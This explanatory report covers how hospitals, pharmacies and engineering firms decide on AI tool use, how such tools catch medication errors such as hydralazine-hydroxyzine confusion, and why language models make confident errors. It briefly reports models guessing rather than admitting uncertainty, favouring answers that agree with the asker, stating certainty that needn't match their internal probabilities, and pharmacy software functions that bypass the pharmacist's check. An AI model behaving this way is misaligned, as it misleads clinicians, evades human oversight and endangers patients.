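# Deciding where AI tools may be used in high-stakes work, who checks their output, and what happens when they fail

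## What is being decided when an AI tool is allowed into safety-relevant work?

Safety-relevant work is work in which a mistake can injure or kill someone, such as dispensing medicines or designing buildings or water systems. Hospitals, pharmacies and engineering firms are now bringing artificial intelligence (AI) into such work. AI here means software that infers from the data it receives how to produce a prediction, a text, a recommendation or a decision.

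Deciding whether to allow an AI tool usually means deciding on a specific use of it, rather than on AI in general. A hospital decides whether a tool may do a particular job at a particular step in getting medicine to a patient, and who checks the result before the patient takes the medicine. An engineering firm decides whether software may draw part of a design, and how much of the drawing an engineer must review before signing it. Both decisions depend on the steps the work already goes through.

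### From prescription to patient, and from draft to seal

In a hospital, a doctor or other prescriber enters an order for a medicine in the patient's electronic record. A pharmacist checks whether the dose is right, whether the patient has a condition that rules the medicine out (a contraindication), and whether it interacts with the patient's other medicines. Pharmacy staff then supply the product, and a pharmacist compares it with the order before it leaves the pharmacy. In online pharmacies, technicians first transcribe the prescriber's directions into a standard format, as *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* describes, and a pharmacist verifies what they typed. If the pharmacist finds an error and sends the directions back, the pharmacy counts it as a near miss, an error caught before it reached the patient.

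"Verification" covers two separate checks. Pharmacists verify an order by asking whether the medicine suits the patient, and they verify a product by checking only that the bottle holds what the prescription names. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* describes the product check as a comparison by eye, and the software in that trial matched pills on their imprint, colour, shape and score line.

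Confused drug names show why it matters which check a tool supports. Suppose a doctor wants hydroxyzine, an antihistamine that relieves itching, but picks hydralazine, a blood-pressure medicine, from an on-screen list. The product check will pass because the bottle contains the drug named in the order. Only someone who wonders why a patient with a rash and normal blood pressure needs hydralazine will find the mistake. This is a drug-name mismatch, which means either that a medicine was ordered, entered or dispensed in place of another because their names look or sound alike, or that a drug name does not fit the patient's condition. A hospital pharmacy might install a tool that compares each order with the patient's diagnoses and flags names that do not fit. This is a form of clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians alerts or recommendations about a patient's care.

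An engineering design starts from a client's brief. The engineer collects data about the site, makes calculations, prepares preliminary drawings and specifications, and revises them until they satisfy the client and the regulations. A licensed engineer then signs the documents and adds a seal, which identifies the engineer responsible for them. In the United States, the seal requires "responsible charge", the legal duty to direct and control the work that one signs and seals. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) defines responsible charge as active engagement from conception to completion, so looking over finished drawings is not enough.

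The society's ethics board applied that definition to AI in Case 24-2, published as NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. An environmental engineer, whose mentor had just retired, used AI software to draft a report on a contaminant and a set of plans for changes to groundwater infrastructure. The engineer reviewed the report thoroughly, cross-checking key facts against journal articles, but gave the plans only a cursory review, although the drafting tool was new to the market and the engineer had never used it. The client then found that the plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features required by local regulations. The board did not object to AI drafting in itself, but it found the engineer at fault for sealing the plans without having kept responsible charge of them. It also faulted the report because the engineer had entered the client's private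 information into the tool without permission and had left out technical citations.

### Five roles for one piece of software

A tool can take any of five roles in either line of work. It can look things up, such as the maximum dose of a drug or the building code clause that governs a handrail. It can draft something for a person to correct, as the engineer's software did. It can check a person's work and raise an alert if something seems wrong, as the drug-name tool does. It can recommend a decision, such as rejecting an order or using a particular beam. Or it can carry out the step itself, without a person deciding on the individual case.

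The same language model could fill all five roles under one product name, but the roles differ in where a wrong output goes. If the drug-name tool misses a bad order, the pharmacist still sees it, and the patient is no worse off than without the tool, provided the pharmacist reads as carefully as before. A drafting tool can introduce an error that no person made, and the patient's safety then depends on the reviewer catching it. Once software releases orders on its own, its mistakes can reach the ward without a pharmacist checking them. A hospital can therefore learn rather little about one role from a good test score in another, and even less from the model's name.

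Pharmacy Times' *Pharmacists, Don't Fear AI* (2025) reports two questions that Steven Smoke, an informatics pharmacist at RWJBarnabas Health, offered colleagues at a December 2025 conference as a quicker way to sort tools. The first is whether the tool predicts one well-defined thing from a large body of relevant data or generates something new. The second is whether it works near the patient or far away, in billing and stock control. Smoke treats this distance as a sign of how many layers of safety lie between the software and the patient's care. It is only a rough sign, because a pharmacist may read every word from a tool that drafts labels and nothing from a tool that approves orders, though both work close to the patient.

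Roles can also shift after the purchase. The Pharmacists' Defence Association, a British trade union, has heard from members about functions in pharmacy record software "which attempt to bypass the clinical check by a pharmacist", according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Proposed standards for responsible and superintendent pharmacists ‘risk patient safety’*. The union wants pharmacies to get the agreement of the superintendent pharmacist, the senior pharmacist who answers for the business, before introducing such functions. In American hospitals, software that verifies orders by itself is still being piloted. Most AI there does administrative work such as sorting paperwork and speeding up insurers' approvals, a director at the American Society of Health-System Pharmacists told the American Pharmacists Association.

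### Who says yes

Permission comes from several levels, and each settles a different part of the question. Legislators decide whether the law forbids a use. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024) points out that neither the state's engineering statute nor the rules under it directly ban AI software. The board also saw no need for new rules. It treats AI like other software, so engineers may use it if they review the output and take responsibility for any work they seal.

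An AI tool and the people who use it may have different regulators. In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency regulates many healthcare AI products as medical devices, while the General Pharmaceutical Council (GPhC) regulates pharmacists, pharmacy technicians and pharmacies. The GPhC's *The use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in pharmacy* (2026) states that the council has no role in assessing the clinical safety or technical performance of AI tools, and that pharmacists remain personally accountable for every decision they make with one. The GPhC can therefore investigate a pharmacist over the use of a tool it has never examined.

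American engineering boards also license people, but their requirements differ. Texas asks for review, while the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors (2025), in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services*, requires that engineers be able to reproduce the output without any AI program and tells them to keep records of the input and output data. North Carolina's requirement is much more demanding, because an engineer can review a drawing for plausibility without being able to produce it.

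Professional bodies such as NSPE cannot license a tool, but they say what good practice is. In its policy *Artificial intelligence in pharmacy practice*, the International Pharmaceutical Federation (FIP) holds that pharmacists must always supervise and validate any AI process related to health care. It leaves governments responsible for testing before sale, audits after sale, and clear liability rules.

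The deployer comes below them. This is the organisation that uses a tool, as distinct from the developer that made it. The GPhC expects pharmacy owners to satisfy themselves that a tool is safe and suits its purpose, to train staff in its limits and to monitor it afterwards, and its inspectors look for evidence that owners have done so. At Mount Sinai Health System in New York, according to Becker's Hospital Review, pharmacy leaders evaluate a proposal first, followed by a pharmacy governance body and then committees of physicians, nurses and pharmacists from across the system. *Artificial Intelligence Guidelines* (2024), published by the American Council of Engineering Companies (ACEC), a trade association, offers engineering firms suggestions on their own policies, confidentiality and contracts with clients.

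The last decision belongs to the individual professional, who chooses case by case whether to use the tool and whether to believe it. This used to be the smallest of these decisions, but in Singapore it now includes making the tool. In May 2026 Synapxe, the national health technology agency, launched a platform that lets any of more than 80,000 public healthcare workers build AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) without writing code. By late August they had built over 12,000 and shared about 300 with colleagues, according to The Straits Times' *New platform to create AI agents available to all public healthcare professionals*. One cardiologist uses his to summarise patients' notes before consultations and says he still verifies the results. The platform has built-in security and data safeguards, but a committee like Mount Sinai's would struggle to examine tools as fast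 as workers are building them.

### The ways a tool can be wrong

A missed error is an error that the tool doesn't flag, as when the hydralazine order goes through without an alert. A false alarm is an alert about something that is correct, as when the tool flags hydralazine for a patient whose high blood pressure nobody had recorded.

How the two balance depends on the base rate, the share of all cases that contain the error. *Designing Human-Centered AI to Prevent Medication Dispensing Errors* puts dispensing errors at around 1.5% of all prescriptions, even with pharmacists verifying them. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust in Automated Pill Recognition* reports rates that can exceed 1%. At 1.5%, a pharmacy that fills 10,000 prescriptions will get 150 wrong. A hypothetical tool might flag 120 of those, missing 30, and also flag 480 of the 9,850 correct ones. Of its 600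 alerts, 120 would point to a real error, so its positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are right, would be 20%. The pharmacist would find nothing wrong after four out of five alerts, even though the tool catches most errors and wrongly flags fewer than 5% of correct prescriptions.

A confident error is a wrong output presented with the same fluency and certainty as a right one. For example, a drafted plan may show a pipe at 300 millimetres where the calculation gives 200, in the same neat lettering as every other dimension. The pharmacists' federation warns in its policy that AI systems can generate false information and cannot verify the accuracy of what they produce.

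Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output, or to stop looking for errors when the system flags none. A pharmacist who used to read the diagnosis beside every order may, after some months with the drug-name tool, read it only when an alert appears. Nobody then checks for the errors the tool misses. Experiments are needed to show how often this happens, but because it can happen, separate scores for the tool and the pharmacist can't reliably predict how well they will perform together.

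### Four pharmacy tools in Singapore

The National University Health System (NUHS), one of Singapore's three public healthcare clusters, announced a pharmacy platform with four AI tools on 28 July 2026. Its pharmacists spend over 350 hours a week on reconciliation, which means comparing patients' medication lists at admission and discharge, according to the launch release by NUHS (2026). They spend another 190 hours on triage and counselling for simple prescriptions and about 310 on verifying inpatient orders. Two of the tools, Admission MedRecon and Discharge MedRecon, compare the lists and flag changes. MedTriage identifies patients who need counselling in person, so that others can collect their medicines from a locker or have them delivered. MedVerify checks orders for problems with dose, contraindications and interactions. In one case it flagged an order that combined metoclopramide,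 which treats nausea, with olanzapine, an antipsychotic, because together they can cause movement disorders. GovInsider's *Singapore's public healthcare cluster built four pharmacy AI tools in nine months* adds that MedVerify recommended rejecting the order and a pharmacist agreed. Under the rule for all four tools, their outputs are recommendations and pharmacists make the final clinical decision.

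None of the four tools is in routine use yet. GovInsider describes them as proofs of concept, and NUHS (2026) says in a longer account of 4 August that the team has completed a first phase of validation and aims to introduce the tools gradually from the end of 2027. The accuracy figures so far are 88.0% for admission reconciliation, 90.5% for discharge, about 95% for MedVerify in preliminary tests and 100% for MedTriage. A single accuracy figure can mislead where errors are rare. If 1.5% of orders were wrong, software that never raised an alert would be 98.5% accurate. A hospital would need to know separately how many dangerous orders MedVerify missed and how many harmless ones it flagged.

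Pharmacists also need enough time to follow the rule about final decisions. NUHS pharmacists review almost 6,600 orders a day in those 310 weekly hours, which comes to about 24 seconds an order over a seven-day week, or 34 seconds over five days. NUHS hopes eventually to save up to 850 pharmacist hours a week, which is all the time its pharmacists now spend on the three tasks together. Saving all of it would leave no time for final decisions, though 850 is presumably a ceiling that nobody expects to reach. The protection the rule gives still depends on how much time remains for each order, and NUHS has not said how many hours it would keep for review.

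Staff at Tan Tock Seng Hospital, also in Singapore, have already used a smaller AI tool in their daily work. According to National Healthcare Group's *Integration of AI-powered Co-pilot Tools for Discharge Prescription Processing Efficiency* (2025), 63 of them used the assistant for discharge prescriptions 1,219 times in three months, saving an average of 1.72 minutes per prescription, or 17% of the processing time. The project team, which was assessing its own work, reports no false positives or false negatives, but only after excluding cases it calls atypical. One member of staff took 1.36 minutes longer per prescription with the tool. The team attributed this to inexperience, since new users tend to spend extra time checking, and expected the delay to shrink as confidence grew. The timings cannot show whether the faster colleagues were more skilled with the tool or were checking less.

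## How well do AI tools catch medication errors such as confused drug names?

Wrong-drug errors are rare compared with other medication errors, but hospitals have found them hard to eliminate. *Indication Alerts Intercept Drug Name Confusion Errors* (Galanter, Bryson and colleagues, 2014) puts the rate at one or more per thousand prescriptions and says confused names are probably the most common cause. Estimates vary widely with the setting and the method of study. *Preventing Wrong-Drug and Wrong-Patient Errors with Indication Alerts in CPOE Systems* (Lambert, 2022) lists a British hospital where pharmacists found 39 wrong-drug errors in 33,012 orders, about 0.1%, and an Iranian kidney ward where a similar review found 17 in 818, or 2%. (CPOE, or computerised provider order entry, is the software in which prescribers place orders.) Lambert also cites a hospital study in which 0.39% of doses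 contained the wrong drug and pharmacists missed a quarter of these, so about one dose in a thousand left the pharmacy with an undetected error.

### How names get confused

Some names look alike. Hydroxyzine and hydralazine begin with the same four letters and end with the same four. Others sound alike when someone says them aloud, and a pharmacist in *What do Australian consumers, pharmacists and prescribers think about documenting indications* gave the example of allopurinol, a gout medicine, and haloperidol, an antipsychotic. Brand names create pairs that generic names would not. Fosamax treats osteoporosis and Flomax treats an enlarged prostate, and nobody would be likely to confuse their generic names, alendronate and tamsulosin. A brand name can also resemble the generic name of a different drug, as Feldene, an anti-inflammatory, resembles felodipine, which lowers blood pressure. (Swapping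 a brand name for a generic one can change a language model's answer too, but that is a separate weakness.)

Order-entry software has added another way to confuse drug names. A prescriber types the first few letters of a name and chooses from a pick-list, where the wrong drug may be one line above the right one. Galanter and colleagues collected 39 pairs of names that prescribers had confused on screen. About half the pairs shared their first three letters, and those pairs accounted for 81% of the errors. Only three of the 39 pairs appeared on the most widely circulated list of confusing drug names, so a hospital that guarded only against the pairs on that list would have been unprepared for most of its own staff's mix-ups.

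### Tall-man letters, barcodes and pop-ups

Tall-man lettering capitalises the part of a drug name that differs from a similar name, as in hydrOXYzine and hydrALAzine. Laboratory experiments gave mixed results, and in 2014 Galanter and colleagues knew of no published evidence that the lettering reduced errors in real work. They considered barcoding the only common defence with strong evidence. A nurse scans the medicine at the bedside, and the software compares it with the order. Like the pharmacist's product check, this catches a wrong bottle but not a wrong order.

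Pharmacies have also used pop-up warnings that follow a fixed rule. *Preventing dispensing errors by alerting for drug confusions* surveyed pharmacists and technicians about software that showed a warning whenever someone first dispensed a drug from a list of confusable names. One warning, for example, asked whether they meant dexamethasone or dexamphetamine. About 86% of respondents had noticed the warning. Of those, three-quarters said they had checked the drug, and 8.8% said the warning had prevented a mix-up in their pharmacy. Another 76% said it had made no difference because they already had the right drug. These are recollections rather than counted errors, so they can't give a rate, but they do show the weakness of a warning that depends only on the drug's name, which is that it appears whether or not the order is correct.

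### One order, three checks

The doctor who picked hydralazine instead of hydroxyzine could be treating a woman with an itchy rash whose record lists eczema and no other condition. The order would read "hydralazine 25 mg by mouth every six hours as needed for itching." The dose wouldn't reveal the mistake, because 25 mg is an ordinary dose of either drug.

String similarity compares the two names letter by letter. Hydroxyzine and hydralazine both have 11 letters, and changing three of them ("oxy" to "ala") turns one name into the other. One simple score is the share of letters that stay the same, 1 − 3/11, or 0.73. Another uses adjacent pairs of letters. Each name has ten pairs, and six (hy, yd, dr, zi, in, ne) occur in both, so the score is 2 × 6 / (10 + 10) = 0.6. The software then compares the score with a threshold. Galanter and colleagues used two more elaborate measures, Bisim for spelling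 and Editex for sound, with a threshold of 0.40 that they admitted was somewhat arbitrary.

The two names are easy to confuse by this test, and the software could show a warning. But the calculation uses no information about the patient, so the score would be the same for a man with dangerously high blood pressure who needs hydralazine. String similarity therefore works well for listing risky pairs, but it is a poor way to decide whether a particular order is wrong.

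A diagnosis check compares the drug with the patient's diagnoses and ignores the spelling. It looks up hydralazine in a table of drugs and the conditions they treat, finds high blood pressure, and searches the woman's problem list, where her current diagnoses are recorded. High blood pressure isn't there, so the software prompts the doctor for a reason, and the doctor will probably see the mistake. If she had high blood pressure as well as eczema, the order would have gone through. The check also depends on which drugs are in the table. At Galanter and colleagues' hospital, hydralazine could trigger an alert but hydroxyzine couldn't, because the team had chosen drugs with few uses. The check would therefore have missed an order for hydroxyzine when the patient needed hydralazine.

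A language model can read the whole order, including the words "for itching". It can connect itching with antihistamines, point out that hydralazine isn't one, and suggest that the doctor meant hydroxyzine. This would work even if the woman had high blood pressure on her record, which is where the diagnosis table fails. But if high blood pressure was on her record and the doctor had left out the reason for the drug, the order would look normal, and the model would need her blood pressure readings or clinical notes to flag a possible error. Participants in the Australian study expected written reasons to help people in the same way. Unlike the table, the model can also invent a problem with a correct order or a use for a wrong one.

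### Alerts that ask for a diagnosis

Hospitals tried the diagnosis check on real orders long before language models. Galanter and colleagues studied it at the University of Illinois hospital and its clinics from April 2006 to February 2012. If a prescriber ordered one of the chosen drugs for a patient without a matching diagnosis, an alert suggested some likely diagnoses. The prescriber could add one, click past the alert or cancel the order. The team had originally built the alerts to keep problem lists up to date.

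To find name confusions, the researchers searched 127,458 alerts for cases in which a prescriber started an order, dropped it after the alert, and within five minutes ordered a drug with a similar name for the same patient. Prescribers had dropped 2,410 orders, and 731 of these fit that pattern. Two clinicians then read the charts separately, and the team discarded any case in which either saw a plausible reason for the first drug. That left 176 intercepted errors, or 1.4 per 1,000 alerts.

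Of the 176 interceptions, 100 were orders for another form of fluticasone by prescribers who wanted the nasal spray. These were real mistakes, but the prescribers had confused two products containing the same drug. Without those cases, the rate is about 0.6 per 1,000 alerts. The rate also varied widely between drugs. There were six interceptions in 19 alerts for nitroprusside, which few doctors ordered, and one in 13,625 for simvastatin. For hydralazine, there were 11 in 4,346. In two of those 11, the prescriber had wanted the antihistamine hydroxyzine, and in six, another antihistamine, diphenhydramine.

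Some of these prescribers might have noticed the mistake without an alert, and the Illinois study had no comparison group to show how many. Lambert, who had worked on that study, later led a project that compared the weeks before and after similar alerts were introduced at hospitals in New York and at hospitals and clinics in the Chicago area. Before the alerts, prescribers dropped an order and replaced it with one for a similar-sounding drug 280 times per 100,000 orders, counting only orders that would have triggered an alert. Afterwards, the figure was 373. The alerts therefore seem to have added about 93 corrections per 100,000 orders, and around three-quarters of the corrections made with alerts in place would probably have happened anyway. Wrong-drug orders that prescribers signed and then retracted also declined week by week, which is consistent with prescribers catching more mistakes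 before signing. The COVID-19 pandemic disrupted part of the New York data, and a technical fault stopped the team from counting dropped orders at one campus.

The main strength of both studies is that they observed real prescribers with real patients. But they counted only the mistakes that prescribers corrected, so they don't show how many wrong orders went through after someone clicked past the alert. Galanter and colleagues suspected that a hurried doctor would make more of these mistakes and notice fewer of them. The alerts used fixed rules with no AI, and a hospital considering a language model for this job should probably ask whether it does better than these rule-based alerts.

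### MEDIC at Amazon Pharmacy

MEDIC, short for "medication direction copilot", is the best-known language-model system used in a working pharmacy. It deals with directions, the instructions for how much of a medicine to take, how, and how often. Mistakes in directions can be fatal. *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* gives the example of methotrexate, which a prescriber may order once weekly and a technician may type as once daily.

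MEDIC prepares suggested directions for the technician in stages. A set of rules first expands the prescriber's abbreviations and corrects the format. A small language model then picks out the parts of the direction, such as the verb, dose, route and frequency. The developers trained it on 1,000 real directions labelled by specialists and 10,000 artificial ones made from the same parts. Finally, the software assembles a standard sentence and compares it with a catalogue of medicines. If the model has extracted "apply" but the catalogue lists the product as a tablet to be taken by mouth, MEDIC makes no suggestion. This happens in roughly a fifth of cases. A separate function compares what the technician typed with what the prescriber wrote and flags differences.

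Withholding suggestions for difficult prescriptions helped MEDIC make fewer errors overall than a larger language model that its developers had trained on 1.5 million directions. Reviewers examined the output of both for 1,200 prescriptions. Where MEDIC made a suggestion, the larger model made only 0.58 times as many errors of the kind a pharmacist would have to send back. Across all 1,200, it made 1.51 times as many, because it also produced confident directions for the prescriptions that MEDIC had declined.

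Amazon Pharmacy then put MEDIC into live use. *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* reports that near misses fell by 33% (95% confidence interval 26% to 40%), and gives the 33% figure in its abstract, results and discussion. Stanford University's *AI ‘copilot’ reduces prescription errors that put patients at risk*, which includes an interview with one of the paper's authors, also gives about 33%. PSNet, the patient-safety website of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, mistakenly gives 3% in its summary of the paper, presumably because it dropped a digit.

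This was a before-and-after comparison with the pharmacy's previous software, which already combined rules with machine learning, so anything else that changed in the same period could have contributed. Most of the authors worked for Amazon. Near misses also fall both when technicians make fewer errors and when pharmacists catch fewer of them. If technicians make 100 errors and pharmacists catch 90, 10 reach patients. If MEDIC cuts the errors to 67 and pharmacists are as careful as before, they will catch about 60, and 7 will reach patients. But if technicians still make 100 errors and pharmacists, trusting the new system, catch only 60, near misses will have fallen by the same third while 40 errors reach patients. Nothing suggests that this happened at Amazon, and the reviewers' comparison makes a real improvement more likely. Still, a pharmacy that uses the same measure should also check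 a sample of the prescriptions its pharmacists have approved.

The flagging function caught 95.1% of past errors that pharmacists had sent back, but its live performance did not match this. The paper attributes the gap to unpredictable human behaviour, system limits and poor data.

MEDIC would probably not help the woman with the rash, because it isn't designed to check the choice of drug. Mohsen Bayati, one of its developers, told Stanford that its task is to supply clear directions "assuming the medication is correctly selected". Hydralazine and hydroxyzine are both oral tablets, so the catalogue would show no conflict, and the label would tell her in standard wording to take hydralazine for itching.

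### Models that review the whole prescription

More recent studies have tested language models on the pharmacist's broader task of finding any error in a prescription. Older models did this badly. In a 2024 comparison cited by Yang, Bian and colleagues (2025) in *Human-Level and Beyond*, GPT-4 scored 5.23 for prescription review and pharmacists scored 9.90. Their own benchmark, RxBench, suggests that newer models have caught up, at least in examinations. It has 2,259 questions from textbooks for clinical pharmacists, covering 14 types of prescription error, including drugs that don't fit the diagnosis. They tested 18 models and gave 100 of the questions to 27 pharmacists from three hospitals in a two-hour closed-book exam. The leading models equalled or beat the pharmacists on some tasks.

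An exam like this tests knowledge under conditions that favour the software. Pharmacists at work can look things up, and a model may have seen the textbooks, or something close to them, during training. Textbook prescriptions also include the facts needed to answer the question, while real ones may lack the diagnosis. Exams are still easy to run and score, and researchers keep using them. *Performance of large language models in prescription review* (Huang, Sun and Liu, 2026) compared five chatbots on 100 prescriptions from a Chinese pharmacists' competition, using the official answers as the standard.

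Case vignettes come closer to hospital work. For *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025) wrote 40 fictional cases across 16 specialties and planted 91 errors, based on errors that pharmacists at their institution had reported. The cases were hard, with a median of 13 medication orders each. Six pharmacists reviewed one set without help and a different set with the output of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model. Each had 90 minutes for seven or eight cases. To get credit for an error, a reviewer had to identify the problem and the medicine, and propose an acceptable remedy that created no new risk.

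Pharmacists found 46% of the errors alone and 61% with the model. On errors that could cause serious harm, pharmacists with the model were 1.5 times as accurate as pharmacists alone. They caught 66% of these errors, while the model by itself caught 52%. The overall difference between pharmacists, the model and the two together was not statistically significant (p = 0.38). With only six pharmacists and widely scattered scores, chance could easily have produced the overall 15-point gap. Pharmacists found fewer dosing errors with the model (43%) than without it (52%). The paper suggests that the model's general training didn't match local dosing practice, and compares the result with a study in which inaccurate AI predictions made radiologists less accurate.

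Later work has overstated this result. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites Ong's team for the finding that model and clinician together detected significantly more errors than either alone. Neither the team's journal article nor the article's earlier version, *Development and Testing of a Novel Large Language Model-Based Clinical Decision Support* (Ong, Jin and colleagues, 2024), supports this. The earlier version used 61 errors in 23 vignettes across 12 specialties. Junior pharmacists with a GPT-4 system found 54.1% of the errors and the system alone found 31.1%, but no pharmacists worked without the system, so the study could not measure how much it helped them.

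Researchers put the errors in vignettes themselves, so they can count the ones that everyone missed. But vignettes can't show how often such errors occur or how pharmacists behave in routine work. Ong's team took its errors from pharmacists' own reports, which leave out the kinds that pharmacists tend not to notice.

Liu's team used real prescriptions instead. They drew 213 at random from the outpatient prescriptions of a large teaching hospital in China in October and November 2025. Two senior pharmacists decided which were faulty, and a third settled disagreements. Two junior pharmacists then reviewed the prescriptions in batches. For each batch, one worked unaided and the other used a language model, and they swapped conditions after two weeks.

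The model, Qwen3-14B, is small enough to run on a computer inside the hospital. For each prescription, the software looked up the drug's code in a database of package inserts and copied the official text on uses, doses, contraindications, interactions and precautions into the model's instructions. The model compared this text with the patient's diagnosis and the order, then reported any problem it found, with the evidence and a recommended action. Without the insert text, the model made false statements about 42 of the 213 prescriptions. Adding the text reduced that number to 10.

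| Reviewer | Faulty prescriptions found (of 62) | Sound prescriptions wrongly flagged (of 151) |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist alone | 34 | 9 |
| Model alone | 62 | 15 |
| Pharmacist with model | 61 | 5 |

With the model's help, the pharmacists found 98% of the faulty prescriptions, up from 55%, and the average review time fell from 2.33 minutes to 1.12. They dismissed 10 of the model's 15 false alarms and accepted the other five. They missed only one faulty prescription, which the model had flagged but the pharmacist judged to be fine.

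The most relevant result for confused names is on prescriptions where the drug didn't fit the diagnosis. Pharmacists alone found 31 of 51 such prescriptions, and with the model they found 50. Comparing the drug with the diagnosis would also expose the hydralazine order. But it's unlikely that many of the 51 were name confusions. At one wrong-drug error per thousand prescriptions, a sample of 213 would contain 0.2 of them on average. About a quarter of the sample had a mismatch, which points to more common causes, such as a diagnosis the doctor never recorded or a drug prescribed for an unapproved use. The study gives good reason to think that a model can notice when drug and diagnosis disagree, but it hardly tests whether the model can pick out the rare mismatch caused by confusing two names.

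Other features of the study probably make the combination look better than it would in practice. Both pharmacists had only one or two years' experience and missed nearly half the faults unaided, so experienced colleagues would have less to gain. The model caught all 62 faults, so the study could not show whether a pharmacist would catch one that the model missed. Nearly three in ten of the prescriptions were faulty, and if faults were rarer, a larger share of the model's alerts would be false. The sample also contained no serious drug interactions. Because the patients had already received their prescriptions, no alert interrupted a doctor or delayed a medicine. Still, the improvement was large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance. On the evidence so far, the case for using a model as a second reader is stronger for mismatched diagnoses than for doses, where Ong's pharmacists did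 worse with the model than without it.

### Why nobody has counted the harm

None of these studies measured whether fewer patients came to harm. The reason is partly arithmetic. The MEDIC paper puts the share of medication errors with adverse consequences at about 1%. If one prescription in 1,000 has the wrong drug and 1% of those hurt someone, harm occurs once in 100,000 prescriptions. Suppose a tool could halve that. For a trial with the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of prescriptions needed in each group is roughly

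7.84 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates of harm without and with the tool. With p₁ at 1 in 100,000 and p₂ at half that, the answer is about 4.7 million.

Wrong-drug errors are probably more dangerous than the average dispensing error. In one hospital study that Lambert cites, they made up about 11% of dispensing errors but 36% of adverse drug events. If they are three times as likely to cause harm, the trial would still need about 1.6 million prescriptions in each group. Few hospitals could supply that many alone, so researchers count near misses and planted errors instead. A large pharmacy chain might have enough prescriptions, but it would also have to find out which patients had been hurt, and MEDIC's developers found it difficult to get consistent reports from patients. The woman with the rash, for example, may feel dizzy for a week, stop taking the tablets and never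 tell the pharmacy.

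## Why do AI tools make confident errors, and what do these look like?

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Developers get these probabilities by training the model on an enormous amount of text until it predicts the next token well. The model does not look up facts unless developers have added a separate step for that.

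Suppose a pharmacist asks for a dose, and the model has written "The usual starting dose is". For a common drug, the training text may repeat the right figure thousands of times, and the model might give that figure a probability of 97%. For a rarely used drug, it might give 10 mg a probability of 35%, 25 mg 30% and 50 mg 20%. The software picks a figure either way, and the pharmacist reads a well-formed sentence. The model learned to write dosing sentences from every drug in its training text, so its wording is fluent even for a drug the text hardly mentions. The probabilities would show the difference, but most products don't display them.

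Researchers who tested five popular chatbots for the journal BMJ Open suggested the same cause for the authoritative tone of wrong answers, according to epocrates, a drug-reference service. They asked each chatbot 10 questions across five health categories. They judged about half the answers problematic and almost 20% highly problematic, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI chatbots give misleading medical advice 50% of the time, study finds*. The chatbots declined to answer only twice.

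### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that training and testing discourage models from answering "I don't know". A "hallucination" is a plausible false statement from a model. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The paper argues that a model will produce some false statements if nothing in its training text allows it to separate them from true ones. A drug dose that follows no pattern and appears only once or twice in that text is a likely candidate for such an error.

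Kalai and colleagues also argue that test scoring encourages guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right then earns 0.2 points on average, so developers who tune their models for high scores end up with models that guess. If a wrong answer were marked −9 instead, a guess with probability p of being right would earn p − 9(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only when p is above 90%. Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to penalise wrong answers in a similar way, because adding a few specialised tests for hallucination would leave the incentive to guess in place.

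Developers also use people's ratings of AI answers to adjust models. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one. They also prefer answers that agree with them, according to research cited in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026). A pharmacist who asks "Hydralazine is fine for itching, isn't it?" may therefore get a worse answer than one who asks what hydralazine treats.

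*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* also describes a mathematical proof that every language model will hallucinate on some possible inputs. The proof has limited relevance to a hospital because it covers all possible questions and gives no error rate for the few thousand medicines a pharmacy stocks.

### Calibration

A tool is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a calibrated tool gives 100 answers at 95% confidence, about 95 will be right. If only 80 are right, the tool is overconfident, and a pharmacist who expected five errors has 20 to find. A hypothetical tool that answers 1,000 drug questions might do this:

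| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 510 | 85% |
| 80% | 300 | 210 | 70% |
| 60% | 100 | 55 | 55% |

A common summary, the expected calibration error, averages the gaps between stated confidence and accuracy, weighting each gap by the share of answers it covers. The gaps here are 10, 10 and 5 points, so the result is 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 5, or 9.5 points. Confidence figures can have a low calibration error and still be unhelpful. This tool is right 775 times in 1,000, so if it attached "77.5%" to every answer, its calibration error would be zero, but the pharmacist couldn't tell from the confidence which answers to check first.

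Researchers disagree about how well calibrated language models are. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites evidence that larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, while *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* holds that models systematically overestimate their chance of being right. The form of the question may explain part of the difference. In a multiple-choice test, the model's confidence applies to one choice among a few. A written answer about dosing might contain a dose, an interval, a maximum, an adjustment for kidney disease and a warning. If each were right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five would be right only 77% of the time. When a chatbot writes "I am 95% certain", those words are also predicted text and needn't match the model's internal probabilities.

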